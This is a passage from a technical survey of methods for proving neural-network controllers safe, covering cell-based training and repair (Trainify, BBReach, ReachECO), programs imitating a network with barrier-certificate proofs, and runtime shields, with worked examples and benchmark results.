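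The proof depends on these boxes being large enough. Trainify computes their edges with SciPy, a general numerical library whose optimizers aren't guaranteed to find the true maximum, so in principle a box could be too small and an arrow could be missing. This is probably not a problem in practice because the benchmarks have fairly simple dynamics, but a proof requires a guarantee that no arrow is missing.

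### Splitting the cells where a proof fails

If a property fails, the model checker returns cells that violate it. Trainify cuts those cells in half, resumes training with the new cells, and verifies the result again. It stops when every property holds. Halving a cell along all n variables would produce 2ⁿ smaller cells, so Trainify cuts only along the variables that the failed property mentions. For AF(p > 0.45), it cuts the position range but not the velocity range.

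Jin and colleagues describe the loop as driven by CEGAR, but it omits CEGAR's test of whether a counterexample is spurious. They explain that this test would require knowing the exact starting state that leads to the violation, which can't be recovered from the cells. Trainify therefore splits a cell whether or not the real system can fail there. This adds extra rounds of training, though they argue that it also improves the controller by giving it finer cells.

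The rule of cutting only along the property's variables can also be too weak. In the example above, the cell has an arrow to itself, so the graph includes a path where the car stays in the cell forever and never reaches the hilltop, just as the traffic light could stay on "go". With an action of 0.001, a real car in this cell loses at least 0.001 of velocity per step, so it has to leave within 20 steps. Cutting the position range doesn't remove the arrow, because each half also has an arrow to itself. The velocity changes much less in one step than the width of its interval, so the box of next states always overlaps the cell it came from. To prove AF(p > 0.45), either the velocity intervals must be narrow from the start or the network must learn to keep out of such cells. Jin and colleagues do not prove that their loop ever finishes.

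### What Trainify proved

However, it finished on all six tasks tested. B1 and B2 in the table are small nonlinear systems that have to reach a target region. Where an item has two numbers, the first is for a smaller network and the second for a larger one.

| Task | Proved properties | Verification time per round | Reward with cells | Reward with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Reaches the hilltop | 26.8 s, 29.1 s | −112, −110 | −116, −111 |
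| | Is fast enough near position 0.2 | 5.9 s, 7.1 s | | |
| Pendulum | Stays within 90° of upright | 1.2 s | −131 | −133 |
| CartPole | Keeps the pole up and the cart on its track for n steps | 3,266 s | 500 | 500 |
| B1 | Reaches the target | 89 s, 66 s | −120, −117 | −120, −118 |
| | Stays in the safe region | 5.3 s, 3.8 s | | |
| B2 | Reaches the target | 1.2 s, 1.3 s | −29, −27 | −26, −24 |
| | Stays in the safe region until then | 1.3 s, 1.7 s | | |
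| Tora | Stays within limits for n steps | 1,132 s, 1,242 s | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Network size makes little difference to Trainify's verification time, because Trainify runs the network without analysing its internals. Verisig 2.0 does analyse them, and it took 45.5 seconds to prove that an ordinary mountain-car controller with 16 neurons per layer reaches the hilltop, and 3,709 seconds for one with 200 per layer.

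Jin and colleagues also report that Verisig proved only 8 of the 16 combinations of property and network for the ordinary controllers, compared with all 16 for Trainify. In six of the other eight cases, Verisig doesn't support the property. In the remaining two, Verisig couldn't decide whether the ordinary B2 controllers always reach the target, and simulations then showed that they don't.

B2 is also the only task on which the cell-based controllers earned less reward. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to floating-point errors, but a difference of more than 10% seems too large for that. Part of it may come from giving up some reward to reach the target every time. On the other tasks, the cell-based controllers earned equal or slightly more reward. When the researchers added small random errors to the measured state, the reward also fell more slowly with cells, because a slightly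 wrong measurement usually falls in the same cell as the right one.

### Fixing the cells in advance

Tian and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Trainify, later dropped the splitting loop. Their tool, BBReach, uses equal-sized cells that the user chooses before training. An extra first layer in the network rounds each state to its cell, so any training algorithm works without further changes.

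BBReach also replaces the graph of all reachable cells with a calculation that follows the system through time. It takes a box of starting states and cuts it along the cell borders. For each piece, it runs the network once to get the action, then computes a box that contains every possible next state. It computes this box using polynomials with a guaranteed error bound, which are more suitable for a proof than SciPy's optimizers. Cutting every box at every step would soon produce a huge number of pieces, so BBReach merges neighbouring boxes of similar size into one slightly larger box. In the experiments, the number of boxes stayed small and stable with merging and grew rapidly without it.

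BBReach proved that all 28 of its test controllers reach their goal without entering an unsafe region. On a six-variable cruise-control task, it took 15.4 seconds for a network with three layers of 20 neurons and 15.2 seconds for one with four layers of 100. Verisig took 113 and 2,617 seconds for ordinary networks of the same sizes. BBReach can't handle ordinary networks, so the difference in times reflects the networks as well as the verifiers. The comparison shows that a controller is much easier to verify if it was trained for verification.

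### Why changing the last action is not enough

When a proof fails, Trainify trains the network further. This adjusts weights that all the cells share, so fixing the behaviour in one cell can break it in another. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) assign new actions to individual cells without changing the weights. They call their method ReachECO, after the engineering change order, a small patch to a finished circuit.

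The difficulty is finding which action to change. In the adaptive cruise control (ACC) benchmark, a car must not run into the car in front. The controller acts ten times a second and can brake at up to 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. This is unrealistic for a car, but it makes the arithmetic easy. A car closing at speed v needs v²/200 metres to avoid a collision.

Suppose the car is 9 metres behind and closing at 40 m/s, and the controller doesn't brake. The gap shrinks to 5 metres after a tenth of a second and to 1 metre after another, and then the cars collide. The proof fails at this last step, but braking at 1 metre is too late, because even with full braking the car covers another 3.5 metres in the next tenth of a second. Braking at 5 metres is also too late. After one step the gap is 1.5 metres and the car is still closing at 30 m/s, so it covers 2.5 metres in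 the next step and collides. At 40 m/s the car needs 8 metres to stop closing, so the collision was already unavoidable when the gap was 5 metres.

The action at 9 metres is the one to change. If the car brakes from there, the gap shrinks to 5.5, 3, 1.5 and finally 1 metre, where the two cars are moving at the same speed.

### How ReachECO finds a repair

ReachECO does this search with boxes instead of single states. It runs its own version of BBReach forward from the starting boxes. For each box, it checks that the system passes through no unsafe state before the next action and cannot be in the losing set at the next action. The losing set contains states from which ReachECO has proved that no available action can prevent a violation. At the start, it may contain only the unsafe states.

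When a box fails, ReachECO looks for a different action that passes both checks. If there isn't one, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for an action there. That action must be safe for two steps, so every box it might lead to must have a safe action of its own. If that fails, ReachECO goes back another step and requires safety for three steps. In the example above, it would find braking at 9 metres on the third attempt.

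The search also adds a box to the losing set if every available action leads from it entirely into lost states. Later searches can then reject an action as soon as it leads into that box, without following the car all the way to the collision.

Repairs for different boxes can conflict. Suppose two boxes lie in the same cell in front of an obstacle, and a car in one can pass only on the left while a car in the other can pass only on the right. The controller has one action for the cell, so it can't do both. To make such conflicts easier to resolve, ReachECO keeps every safe continuation it has found for each box. It gives these to a constraint solver, which looks for one action per cell that satisfies every repair and stays close to the original controller. If no such choice exists, ReachECO takes some of the conflicting repairs back to an earlier step, where the boxes may lie in different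 cells.

After a repair, ReachECO resumes the forward calculation from the first step that the change affects. If all the boxes at one step lie within those of the previous step, the proof covers unlimited time, as with an inductive invariant. Otherwise, it covers a fixed number of steps.

Merging can also make a safe controller look unsafe, because a merged box contains states that none of the original boxes contained. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the last step without merging. If the failure disappears, merging caused it, and ReachECO stops merging at that point instead of changing the controller. Trainify has no such check. ReachECO's check only detects overestimates caused by merging, so it can still mistake other overestimates for real violations.

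### Controllers made of lookup tables

The repair is easiest to apply if the controller is already a digital circuit. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) replaces the multiplications in a neural network with lookup tables. The controller compares each input with a fixed list of thresholds and records one bit per threshold, which is 1 if the input is at least that large. Each table in the first layer reads six of these bits and looks up a one-bit output in a stored list of 64 answers. A second layer of tables does the same with the bits from the first. The controller then counts the 1s and converts the count into an action.

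The thresholds divide the state space into cells. All states in a cell produce the same bits, so they get the same action. A lookup table has no gradient, so training uses an estimate of how changes to the table would affect the result.

ReachECO repairs such a controller by adding a small circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the count. The output for all other cells does not change.

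### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove that the method is sound, provided that the equations of motion are right and the boxes contain every possible next state.

It also always terminates. In outline, each repair imposes a requirement that the current controller does not meet, so it rules out at least one controller, and there are only finitely many controllers because there are finitely many cells and actions. The proof assumes that the constraint solver always finds a joint repair when one exists.

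The third result is a limited form of completeness. ReachECO is certain to return a provably safe controller if it tries every action and if some controller with the same cells would pass the same check, without merging, for the required number of steps. Passing the check includes avoiding every state that ReachECO has proved lost by the end of its run.

Kresse and colleagues call the exhaustive search "largely aspirational", because there can be too many actions to try. With a shorter list, ReachECO still succeeds if the list includes the actions of some suitable controller. Otherwise it may return "unknown", which doesn't prove that the system is impossible to control safely, since the cells may be too coarse or the boxes too loose. If the cells are too coarse, someone has to choose a finer grid and train a new controller, because ReachECO can't split a cell.

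### Results on three benchmarks

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on ACC, docking a spacecraft (Docking2D), and steering a car around two obstacles (Car2D). The thresholds or grids they used determine the numbers of cells.

| Benchmark | State variables | Cells | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, braking formula supplied | 2 | about 6,700 | 91 on average | 2 s |
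| ACC, only collisions defined | 2 | about 6,700 | 153 on average | 19 s |
| Car2D | 4 | 40,000 | 39 | 42 s |
| Docking2D, three controllers | 4 | about 690 million | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15, 23 and 65 min |

Before repair, the five ACC controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 test runs each. After repair, they had no crashes, and ReachECO proved all five safe for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, as expected, since each crash carries a 2,000-point penalty.

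The losing set greatly affected the running time. With starting gaps of up to 30 metres, repair took 163 seconds on average if ReachECO didn't extend the losing set, 29 seconds if it did, and 3 seconds if it received the exact set from the braking formula. For gaps of up to 100 metres without the formula, some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead, which made it infeasible to try 11 different actions at each step. ReachECO succeeded only because the researchers limited it to full braking, which is an easy choice to guess for a car but would be harder for a system with no obvious emergency action.

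Retraining the same kind of controller on the failures the verifier found, with the braking formula supplied, also produced a proof but took 25 seconds instead of 2. It changed the action in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO, and the average change was about nine times as large. Another method, STLGym, fine-tunes an ordinary network and needs only the definition of a collision, but all five of its controllers crashed at least once in testing.

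In Docking2D, the spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as it approaches the dock, and the proof has to follow the spacecraft for more than 850 steps. According to Kresse and colleagues, no entrant in a 2025 verification competition could prove the benchmark's full starting region safe, and their own starting region is larger than the benchmark's. However, the competition used an ordinary network, which is harder to verify than their controller.

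One of the three docking controllers needed no changes. Another passed all 1,000 test runs but needed changes in five cells. The third was safe in only 76% of runs from the starting region and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Even so, the patch nearly doubles the size of the circuit, adding about 6,400 lookup tables to a controller that has about 6,900.

In Car2D, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells, some of which the car almost never visited in simulation. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether these changes prevent rare accidents or only compensate for boxes that still overestimate where the car can go. If a change only compensates for an overestimate, the proof is still valid, but the controller was already safe there without the change.

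### What coarse cells cost

Smaller cells let a controller respond more precisely, but Tian and colleagues found that they made verification slower on each of their benchmarks, and much slower at the finest size. The number of cells also multiplies with every additional state variable. In Trainify's experiments, every property of a two-variable system took less than 90 seconds per round, while CartPole and Tora, which have four variables, took between 19 and 54 minutes. BBReach and ReachECO only process the cells that the system can reach, which let ReachECO handle a docking problem with 690 million cells. Tian and colleagues warn that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

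The loss in performance seems to be small on most tasks. Kresse and Lampert trained lookup-table controllers with 63 thresholds per input for five simulated robots and compared them with ordinary networks. On four robots, the lookup-table controllers' median rewards were about the same or slightly higher. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, the lookup-table controller scored 7,500 and the ordinary network 11,500, because the robot learned to run but ran more slowly.

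A controller with 16 times as many tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input scored over 10,300 on HalfCheetah, so most of the gap was not inherent in the design. But because this experiment enlarged the controller and made the cells finer at the same time, it doesn't show how much of the original loss came from coarse cells. Kresse and Lampert suspect that both the controller's size and the coarse cells contributed.

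These five controllers also have no safety proofs. The largest robot, Humanoid, has 376 inputs, and 63 thresholds on each input give about 10⁶⁷⁹ cells. The closed-loop proofs from Trainify, BBReach and ReachECO all cover systems with two to six state variables.

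## Zhu and colleagues: replacing the network by a program that can be proved safe

Trainify, BBReach and ReachECO make a controller provable by limiting what it can respond to. Zhu and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged, search for a short program that imitates it, and then prove that the program is safe. The proof doesn't involve the network's weights, so it doesn't get harder as the network grows. The method only has to query the network for its action in a given state, and Zhu and colleagues call a network used this way an oracle.

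The approach depends on a conjecture that keeping a system safe requires a simpler rule than controlling it well. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear controller could stand up but couldn't learn to walk efficiently, while one with a well-trained network could. They argue that a linear formula may be enough if safety is the only goal.

### Imitating the network with a formula

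The user starts by writing a sketch, which is a formula with unknown coefficients, much like the programs with holes that Solar-Lezama and colleagues used. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the sketch is

a = θ₁η + θ₂ω

The language also allows powers and products of the state variables, but all of the paper's experiments use linear sketches. The user doesn't have to write conditional statements, because the method adds them later if necessary.

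To choose the coefficients, the method runs the program in a simulator and scores each run. For every safe state the run visits, it subtracts from the score the difference between the program's action and the network's. For every unsafe state, it subtracts a large constant instead. The best coefficients therefore keep the program's actions close to the network's while avoiding unsafe states.

The runs use the program's actions, not the network's. Otherwise, the program might agree with the network in every state the network visits, then drift into states where nobody had compared the two.

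The search for coefficients is random. At each step, it picks a random direction δ, scores the program with the coefficients θ + νδ and θ − νδ, where ν is a small number, and updates the coefficients:

θ ← θ + α · (score at θ + νδ − score at θ − νδ)/ν · δ

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose the oracle for the cart from earlier sections outputs −2x, the sketch is u = θx, and each run consists of three states starting from x = 1. The search starts at θ = 0 and, with ν = 0.1 and δ = 1, tries θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1. With θ = 0.1, the cart moves through 1, 1.01 and 1.02, and the differences between the program's actions and the oracle's add up to about 6.36. With θ = −0.1, the cart moves through 1, 0.99 and 0.98, and the differences add up to about 5.64. The scores are the negatives of these totals, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to −0.72, about a third of the way to the oracle's −2.

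This search doesn't need derivatives, which helps because the score jumps when a run enters an unsafe state. For the pendulum, it found a = −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes the pendulum strongly to the left when it leans right and is still falling that way.

The penalty makes unsafe programs unlikely, but the search tries only a limited number of runs, each of limited length. As with ART, a poor search can't make the final proof wrong, because the program still has to pass a separate check.

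### Why three conditions cover unlimited time

The check looks for a barrier function E, which Zhu and colleagues require to be a polynomial in the state variables. The user chooses its maximum degree, which was 4 in most of the experiments. E is then a sum of all the monomials up to that degree, each with an unknown coefficient. With two state variables and degree 4, there are 15 coefficients to find. They must meet the usual three conditions for a barrier function:

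E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s

E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s

E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 for every step from a state s to the next state s′

Every run begins in a starting state, where E is at most zero. No step can increase E, so it stays at most zero however many steps the run takes. Since E is positive in every unsafe state, the run can never reach an unsafe state. The states where E is at most zero form an inductive invariant.

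Prajna and Jadbabaie gave this argument for systems that change continuously in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), replacing the condition on steps with one on E's rate of change. They also gave a version with a weaker condition, which requires only that E not be increasing where it equals zero. That is enough in continuous time because E can't become positive without passing through zero. For a system that moves in steps, the corresponding condition is that a state where E is at most zero always leads to another such state.

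Zhu and colleagues use the stricter condition because it makes the search easier. If two functions E₁ and E₂ satisfy the three conditions, so does every weighted average αE₁ + (1 − α)E₂ with α between 0 and 1, because an average of positive numbers is positive and an average of functions that never increase never increases. The valid functions therefore form a convex set, which efficient solvers can search without getting stuck at a local optimum. The weaker condition lacks this property because it depends on where the function is zero, and the average is generally zero at different states from E₁ and E₂.

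The stricter condition excludes some safe controllers. The two-cell controller from the previous section keeps the cart within [−1, 1], but near the centre the cart alternates between pairs of positions such as 0.05 and −0.15. The stricter condition doesn't let E rise in either direction, so E must have the same value at both positions. The same applies to x and x − 0.2 for every x between 0 and 0.2, and the only polynomials that satisfy this are constants. A constant can't be positive in the unsafe states and at most zero in the starting states, so no polynomial proves this controller safe under the stricter condition, although x² − 1 does under the weaker one.

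### Finding the polynomial

Each condition requires some polynomial to be nonnegative in some region. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Solvers therefore try to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it is never negative.

The cart with u = −2x shows how this leads to a proof. Its starting positions satisfy 0.25 − x² ≥ 0, its unsafe positions satisfy x² − 4 ≥ 0, and each step takes x to 0.8x. For E(x) = x² − 1, the three conditions follow from three identities:

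E(x) = 3 + (x² − 4)

−E(x) = 0.75 + (0.25 − x²)

E(x) − E(0.8x) = (0.6x)²

In an unsafe position, the bracket in the first line is at least zero, so E is at least 3. In a starting position, the bracket in the second line is at least zero, so E is at most −0.75. The third line is a square, so E never increases. Anyone can check these identities by multiplying them out. In harder cases, the solver may also multiply the brackets by sums of squares, and it searches for these multipliers and the coefficients of E together.

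Prajna and Jadbabaie explain how a computer does this. It writes the polynomial as ZᵀQZ, where Z is a list of monomials and Q is a matrix of numbers. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, which means that ZᵀQZ can't be negative whatever numbers replace the monomials. Finding this Q is a convex problem called a semidefinite program. For fixed degrees, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but it can still grow fast. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 4,845 in 16 variables.

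A polynomial can also be nonnegative without being a sum of squares, in which case the solver misses a valid proof. This makes the method less complete but not unsound.

Rounding can make it unsound, however. Semidefinite solvers use floating-point numbers, so their identities may hold only approximately. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) warns that such errors can lead to invalid certificates and uses symbolic checking to avoid them. *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* instead converts the numerical answer into rational coefficients that satisfy the conditions exactly. Zhu and colleagues found their invariants with Mosek, a numerical solver, so a proof used in a safety case would need a check of this kind.

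### Covering the starting states with several programs

In the usual CEGIS loop, the verifier returns a case in which a bad candidate fails. When the search for E finds no polynomial, it can't return a run that ends in an accident, and there may be no such run.

Zhu and colleagues solve this by changing what counts as a counterexample. In their loop, a counterexample is a starting state for which there is no proof yet. The loop works as follows:

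1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers so far. At the beginning, this can be any starting state.
2. Draw a box around it large enough to contain all the starting states.
3. Search for a program that imitates the network from the starting states inside the box, then search for an E that proves this program safe.
4. If there is no proof, halve the size of the box and repeat step 3.
5. If there is a proof, store the program with its invariant. Stop if the stored invariants cover every starting state, and otherwise return to step 1.

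An SMT solver checks the coverage, so no starting state can slip through between samples.

Halving the box resembles the splitting in branch-and-bound, but it makes the search easier instead of tightening a bound. Each program has to be safe only when started in a smaller set of states, and its coefficients can differ from those of the programs for other boxes.

A stored invariant usually covers more than its box. The condition that E never increases applies to every step, wherever the run began, so the program is safe when started from any state in the invariant. A few programs may therefore cover a large set of starting states.

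The result is a single program made of if-else statements. It checks the invariants in order and uses the formula paired with the first one that contains the current state. If none of them contains the state, the program aborts.

Switching between safe controllers can be dangerous, because each may undo what the other was doing. Here the invariants make it safe. Suppose the program is using its second formula. The current state lies in the second invariant, so the next state does too. If the next state also lies in the first invariant, the program switches to the first formula and never switches back, because that formula keeps the system inside the first invariant. Otherwise, it keeps using the second formula. With more formulas, every switch is to one earlier in the list, so a program with n formulas switches at most n − 1 times. If the system starts in a permitted state, it is always in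 at least one invariant, and no invariant contains an unsafe state, so the program never reaches the line that aborts.

### The Duffing oscillator

The paper's worked example is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity y, and the controller applies a force a. The velocity changes at the rate

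−0.6y − x − x³ + a

The oscillator starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. It is unsafe if x or y leaves the range from −5 to 5. The controller should bring it to rest at x = 0. The sketch is θ₁x + θ₂y.

The loop happened to pick (−0.46, −0.36) as its first starting state. For a box around this state, it found the program P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y and this invariant, φ₁:

20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680 ≤ 0

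The term −1.41y acts as a brake because it always pushes against the motion. The term 0.39x pushes gently outward and partly cancels the pull of the spring.

The loop then found a starting state outside φ₁, at x = 2.249 and y = 2. Here the left side of φ₁ is about 1,129, far above zero. This state led to another program, P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y, which brakes harder, and another invariant, φ₂:

12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619 ≤ 0

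At the same state, the left side of φ₂ is about −164. After P₂ runs for 0.01 seconds, the modeled oscillator is at about (2.269, 1.825), and the left side has dropped to −181.

Neither invariant contains the whole rectangle of starting states. φ₁ contains both corners on the left, where x = −2.5, and neither corner on the right. φ₂ contains both corners on the right and neither on the left. Together they cover the rectangle, so the loop stops and returns this program:

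if φ₁ holds, return 0.39x − 1.41y

else if φ₂ holds, return 0.88x − 2.34y

else abort

From (2.249, 2), the program begins with P₂. The oscillator moves further right, to about 2.37, then turns back. After about 0.4 seconds it enters φ₁, and P₁ controls it from then on.

The full proof can't be confirmed from the printed coefficients alone. At x = 0 and y = −40, an unsafe state, the left side of φ₁ is −17,160, but the proof requires a positive number. A y⁴ term with a coefficient of 0.04 would correct this but would disappear when the coefficients are rounded to one decimal place, so the problem may be only in the printed version. It also wouldn't matter in practice, because the oscillator can't jump from the safe region to a velocity of −40 in a hundredth of a second.

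### When the search finds no invariant

Zhu and colleagues write that neither P₁ nor P₂ enforces safety by itself from all starting states. What the example shows is that neither invariant covers all of them, which is a weaker statement. P₁ is in fact safe from (2.249, 2), the state that led to the second program. To see this, consider a kind of energy:

V = y²/2 + 0.305x² + x⁴/4

If P₁ acts continuously, V changes at the rate −2.01y², so it never rises above its starting value of 9.94. V would have to be at least 12.5 for the velocity to reach 5 in either direction, and more than 160 for the position to reach 5. The oscillator therefore stays safe under P₁, and the method added P₂ only because it had no proof of this for that state.

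This is partly because the solver accepts any E that satisfies the conditions rather than searching for the one with the largest invariant. A different E for the same program might have covered more starting states.

In principle, a safe system usually has a barrier function E. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) first explains this with a system of four states. State 1 is the start and state 4 is unsafe, and the system can go from 1 to 2 and from 2 to either 3 or 4. No barrier function exists, because the system can reach the unsafe state. E would have to be at most zero at state 1 and positive at state 4, but it can't increase along a step. If the system could go from 4 to 2 instead of from 2 to 4, it would be safe, and E could be 1 at state 4 and 0 everywhere else.

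Prajna and Rantzer extend this result to continuous-time systems under some technical conditions. One condition is that some function decreases everywhere in the region under study. This is impossible if the region contains a point where the system can rest, as it does for any controller that settles at a target. They show that leaving out a small area around the resting point often avoids this problem.

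However, the theorem guarantees a smooth function, which need not be a polynomial of degree 4. When the search fails, the program may be unsafe, the degree may be too low, or the right polynomial may exist but not yield sums of squares. On the pendulum, for example, degree 2 was too low but degree 4 was enough. Another option, from *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, is to combine two simple functions that can't prove safety separately into a certificate that can.

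The loop may also run forever, because there are infinitely many possible coefficients and starting states. ReachECO, by contrast, is guaranteed to terminate. If the loop keeps failing, the box around the chosen state keeps shrinking, and nothing limits how small the box can get or how many starting states the loop has to try. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a failure in a very small box means either that the network itself is unsafe from that state or that the sketch is too simple. The loop did finish on all of their benchmarks.

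### Why the program needs a network to imitate

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for training a large network first, even when the goal is a formula with two coefficients. The first is that one formula may not be enough. When they limited the pendulum to 23° from upright, their tool returned a program with three formulas, and they conclude that a single safe linear formula is difficult or impossible to find. The Duffing example weakens this argument because it shows that the tool can add a formula needed only for the proof.

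Their other reason is that training can miss a suitable formula even if one exists. They tried to train a linear controller to keep a pendulum upright with actions strictly between −1 and 1, as a low-power motor might require. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search succeeded, despite many attempts to tune the learning rates and rewards. Networks were much easier to train, and with one as the oracle, the method quickly found a linear controller that stayed within the limits.

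Zhu and colleagues blame overfitting, which seems an odd explanation for a formula with so few coefficients. The quality of the feedback may matter more. A reward measures how well an action or a run turned out, while the oracle provides a target action in every state. Their method also uses random search to find the coefficients, so the main change was the objective.

This is one experiment, and the paper gives no numbers for it. The comparison also covers only learning methods, although control engineers can often calculate a linear controller directly from a system's equations, which the method already needs for the proof. The case for the oracle is stronger if the network stays in use, because the program then serves mainly as a runtime shield, and a program that resembles the network should override it less often.

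### The model behind the proof

The proof applies to a set of equations, which the real system may not follow exactly. Zhu and colleagues require polynomial equations, so they replace other functions with Taylor expansions. For example, a pendulum's equations contain sin η, and a common replacement is η − η³/6. At 20°, the two differ by about one part in 8,000. At 90°, where the pendulum counts as fallen in the original example, the replacement gives 0.925 instead of 1.

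They also replace continuous motion with steps of a hundredth of a second. They use Euler's method, which assumes that every variable keeps changing at its current rate until the next step:

s′ = s + f(s, a) · t

Here f gives the rates of change and t is the length of the step. This approximation can change what is provable, as the energy V shows. Suppose the Duffing oscillator, controlled by P₁, is at x = 2 with velocity 0. One Euler step leaves the position unchanged and sets the velocity to −0.0922, so V rises by about 0.004, although it never rises in continuous time. If (2.249, 2) is the only starting state, V − 12.5 is therefore a valid barrier function for the continuous equations but not for the Euler model.

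An error in the other direction would be more serious, because the model would then look safer than the system. If a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size, Euler's method makes it grow by 1% in a hundredth of a second, while the true figure is 1.005%. The error is tiny, but an invariant has to hold at every step. Such an error makes no difference where E drops by a wide margin, as it does from −164 to −181, but it could make the condition false where E barely drops. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Euler's method can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear systems and point to more precise methods, such as Runge-Kutta. Unlike BBReach's calculation, these reduce the error but don't by themselves give a guaranteed bound on it.

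If nobody knows the equations, Zhu and colleagues suggest inferring them from experiments. The proof then also depends on how accurate the inferred equations are.

Zhu and colleagues allow for errors by adding a disturbance d to the rates of change and requiring the proof to work for every d within fixed bounds. They assume that tight bounds can be estimated by fitting a normal distribution to the disturbances while the system runs. But a normal distribution has no bounds, so any cutoff will sometimes be too low. Suppose a single disturbance takes a new, independent value a hundred times a second. It will exceed a cutoff of three standard deviations about once every four seconds, and a cutoff of five about once every five hours. The proof doesn't cover those moments, though the system may well survive them.

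Disturbances also conflict with the condition that E never increases. Suppose gusts of wind can move the cart by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step, so that x′ = 0.8x + w. The cart can then move from any position within 0.05 of the centre to any other such position in one step, so E must have the same value at all of them. Again, only constants meet this requirement. Yet the cart is safe, because from anywhere in [−1, 1] it moves to within 0.9 of the centre. The weaker condition, that E stays at most zero once it is at most zero, is easy to satisfy here. Zhu and colleagues say that their method supports disturbances, so their tool presumably checks something less strict than the printed condition for such systems.

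When disturbances are random, a statement about probability may be more suitable than a hard bound. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* shows how to use a barrier function to compute an upper limit on the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state. This doesn't prove that an accident is impossible, but it also doesn't require knowing the largest gust of wind that could occur.

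## The shield: letting the network act inside a proven boundary

Since the program's safety proof doesn't carry over to the network, Zhu and colleagues run both and choose between them at every step. Their shield works as follows:

1. It takes the network's action for the current state and uses the system's equations to predict the next state.
2. If the predicted state is in the program's invariant, the network's action goes ahead.
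3. If not, the program's action replaces it.

If the predictions are right, the combined system starts in the invariant and never leaves it, so it stays safe indefinitely. The shield lets the network act only after checking that the next state is inside the invariant, and the program is proven to keep the state inside when it acts instead. This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it would hold even for a network that chose its actions at random.

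Suppose the network on the cart computes u = −25x, which would send the cart off the track by itself, and the program computes u = −2x with the invariant |x| ≤ 1. The network multiplies the position by −1.5 at each step, so the shield lets it act only while the cart is within two thirds of a metre of the centre. From 0.5, the network moves the cart to −0.75. Its next action would take the cart to 1.125, so the program acts instead and moves it to −0.6. The network then moves it to 0.9, and the program brings it back to 0.72 and then 0.576 before the network acts again. The cart stays within the invariant but doesn't settle, because the shield enforces only safety.

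The network has to meet a weaker condition than the program. The barrier function E must never increase under the program, but the network may increase it as long as E stays at or below zero. The two-cell cart controller, which has no polynomial proof under the program's stricter condition, would never trigger a shield built from u = −2x and E(x) = x² − 1.

### The earlier shield for finite systems

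In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues had already built shields for systems that a finite model can describe. Their example is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its position for three seconds after each switch. The shield doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres, because another six litres could flow in before the valve can close.

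To find such limits automatically, the method treats control as a game. In each round, the environment picks what happens next and the controller picks an action. The environment wins if the system ever breaks a rule. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The computer works out the winning region, the set of all states from which the controller can keep the system from ever breaking a rule. The shield then allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the system in this region.

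Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield interferes as little as possible, given the finite model. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later action can prevent. The shield of Zhu and colleagues has no such guarantee and may override harmless actions, because its polynomial invariant is only a set for which the solver found a proof.

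Its advantage is that it works directly on continuous states and actions. Zhu and colleagues argue that finite models of continuous systems tend to be either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse, and that tools for building them often take hours even with four state variables. Some earlier shields handled continuous systems using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but that method was limited to about five variables.

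### Fifteen benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues tested their shields on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 state variables. They ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, for a total of five million decisions per system. The table shows six of the systems. Failures are those of the unshielded network, interventions are the steps at which the shield replaced an action, and the last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settled.

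| System | Variables | Failures | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
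| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

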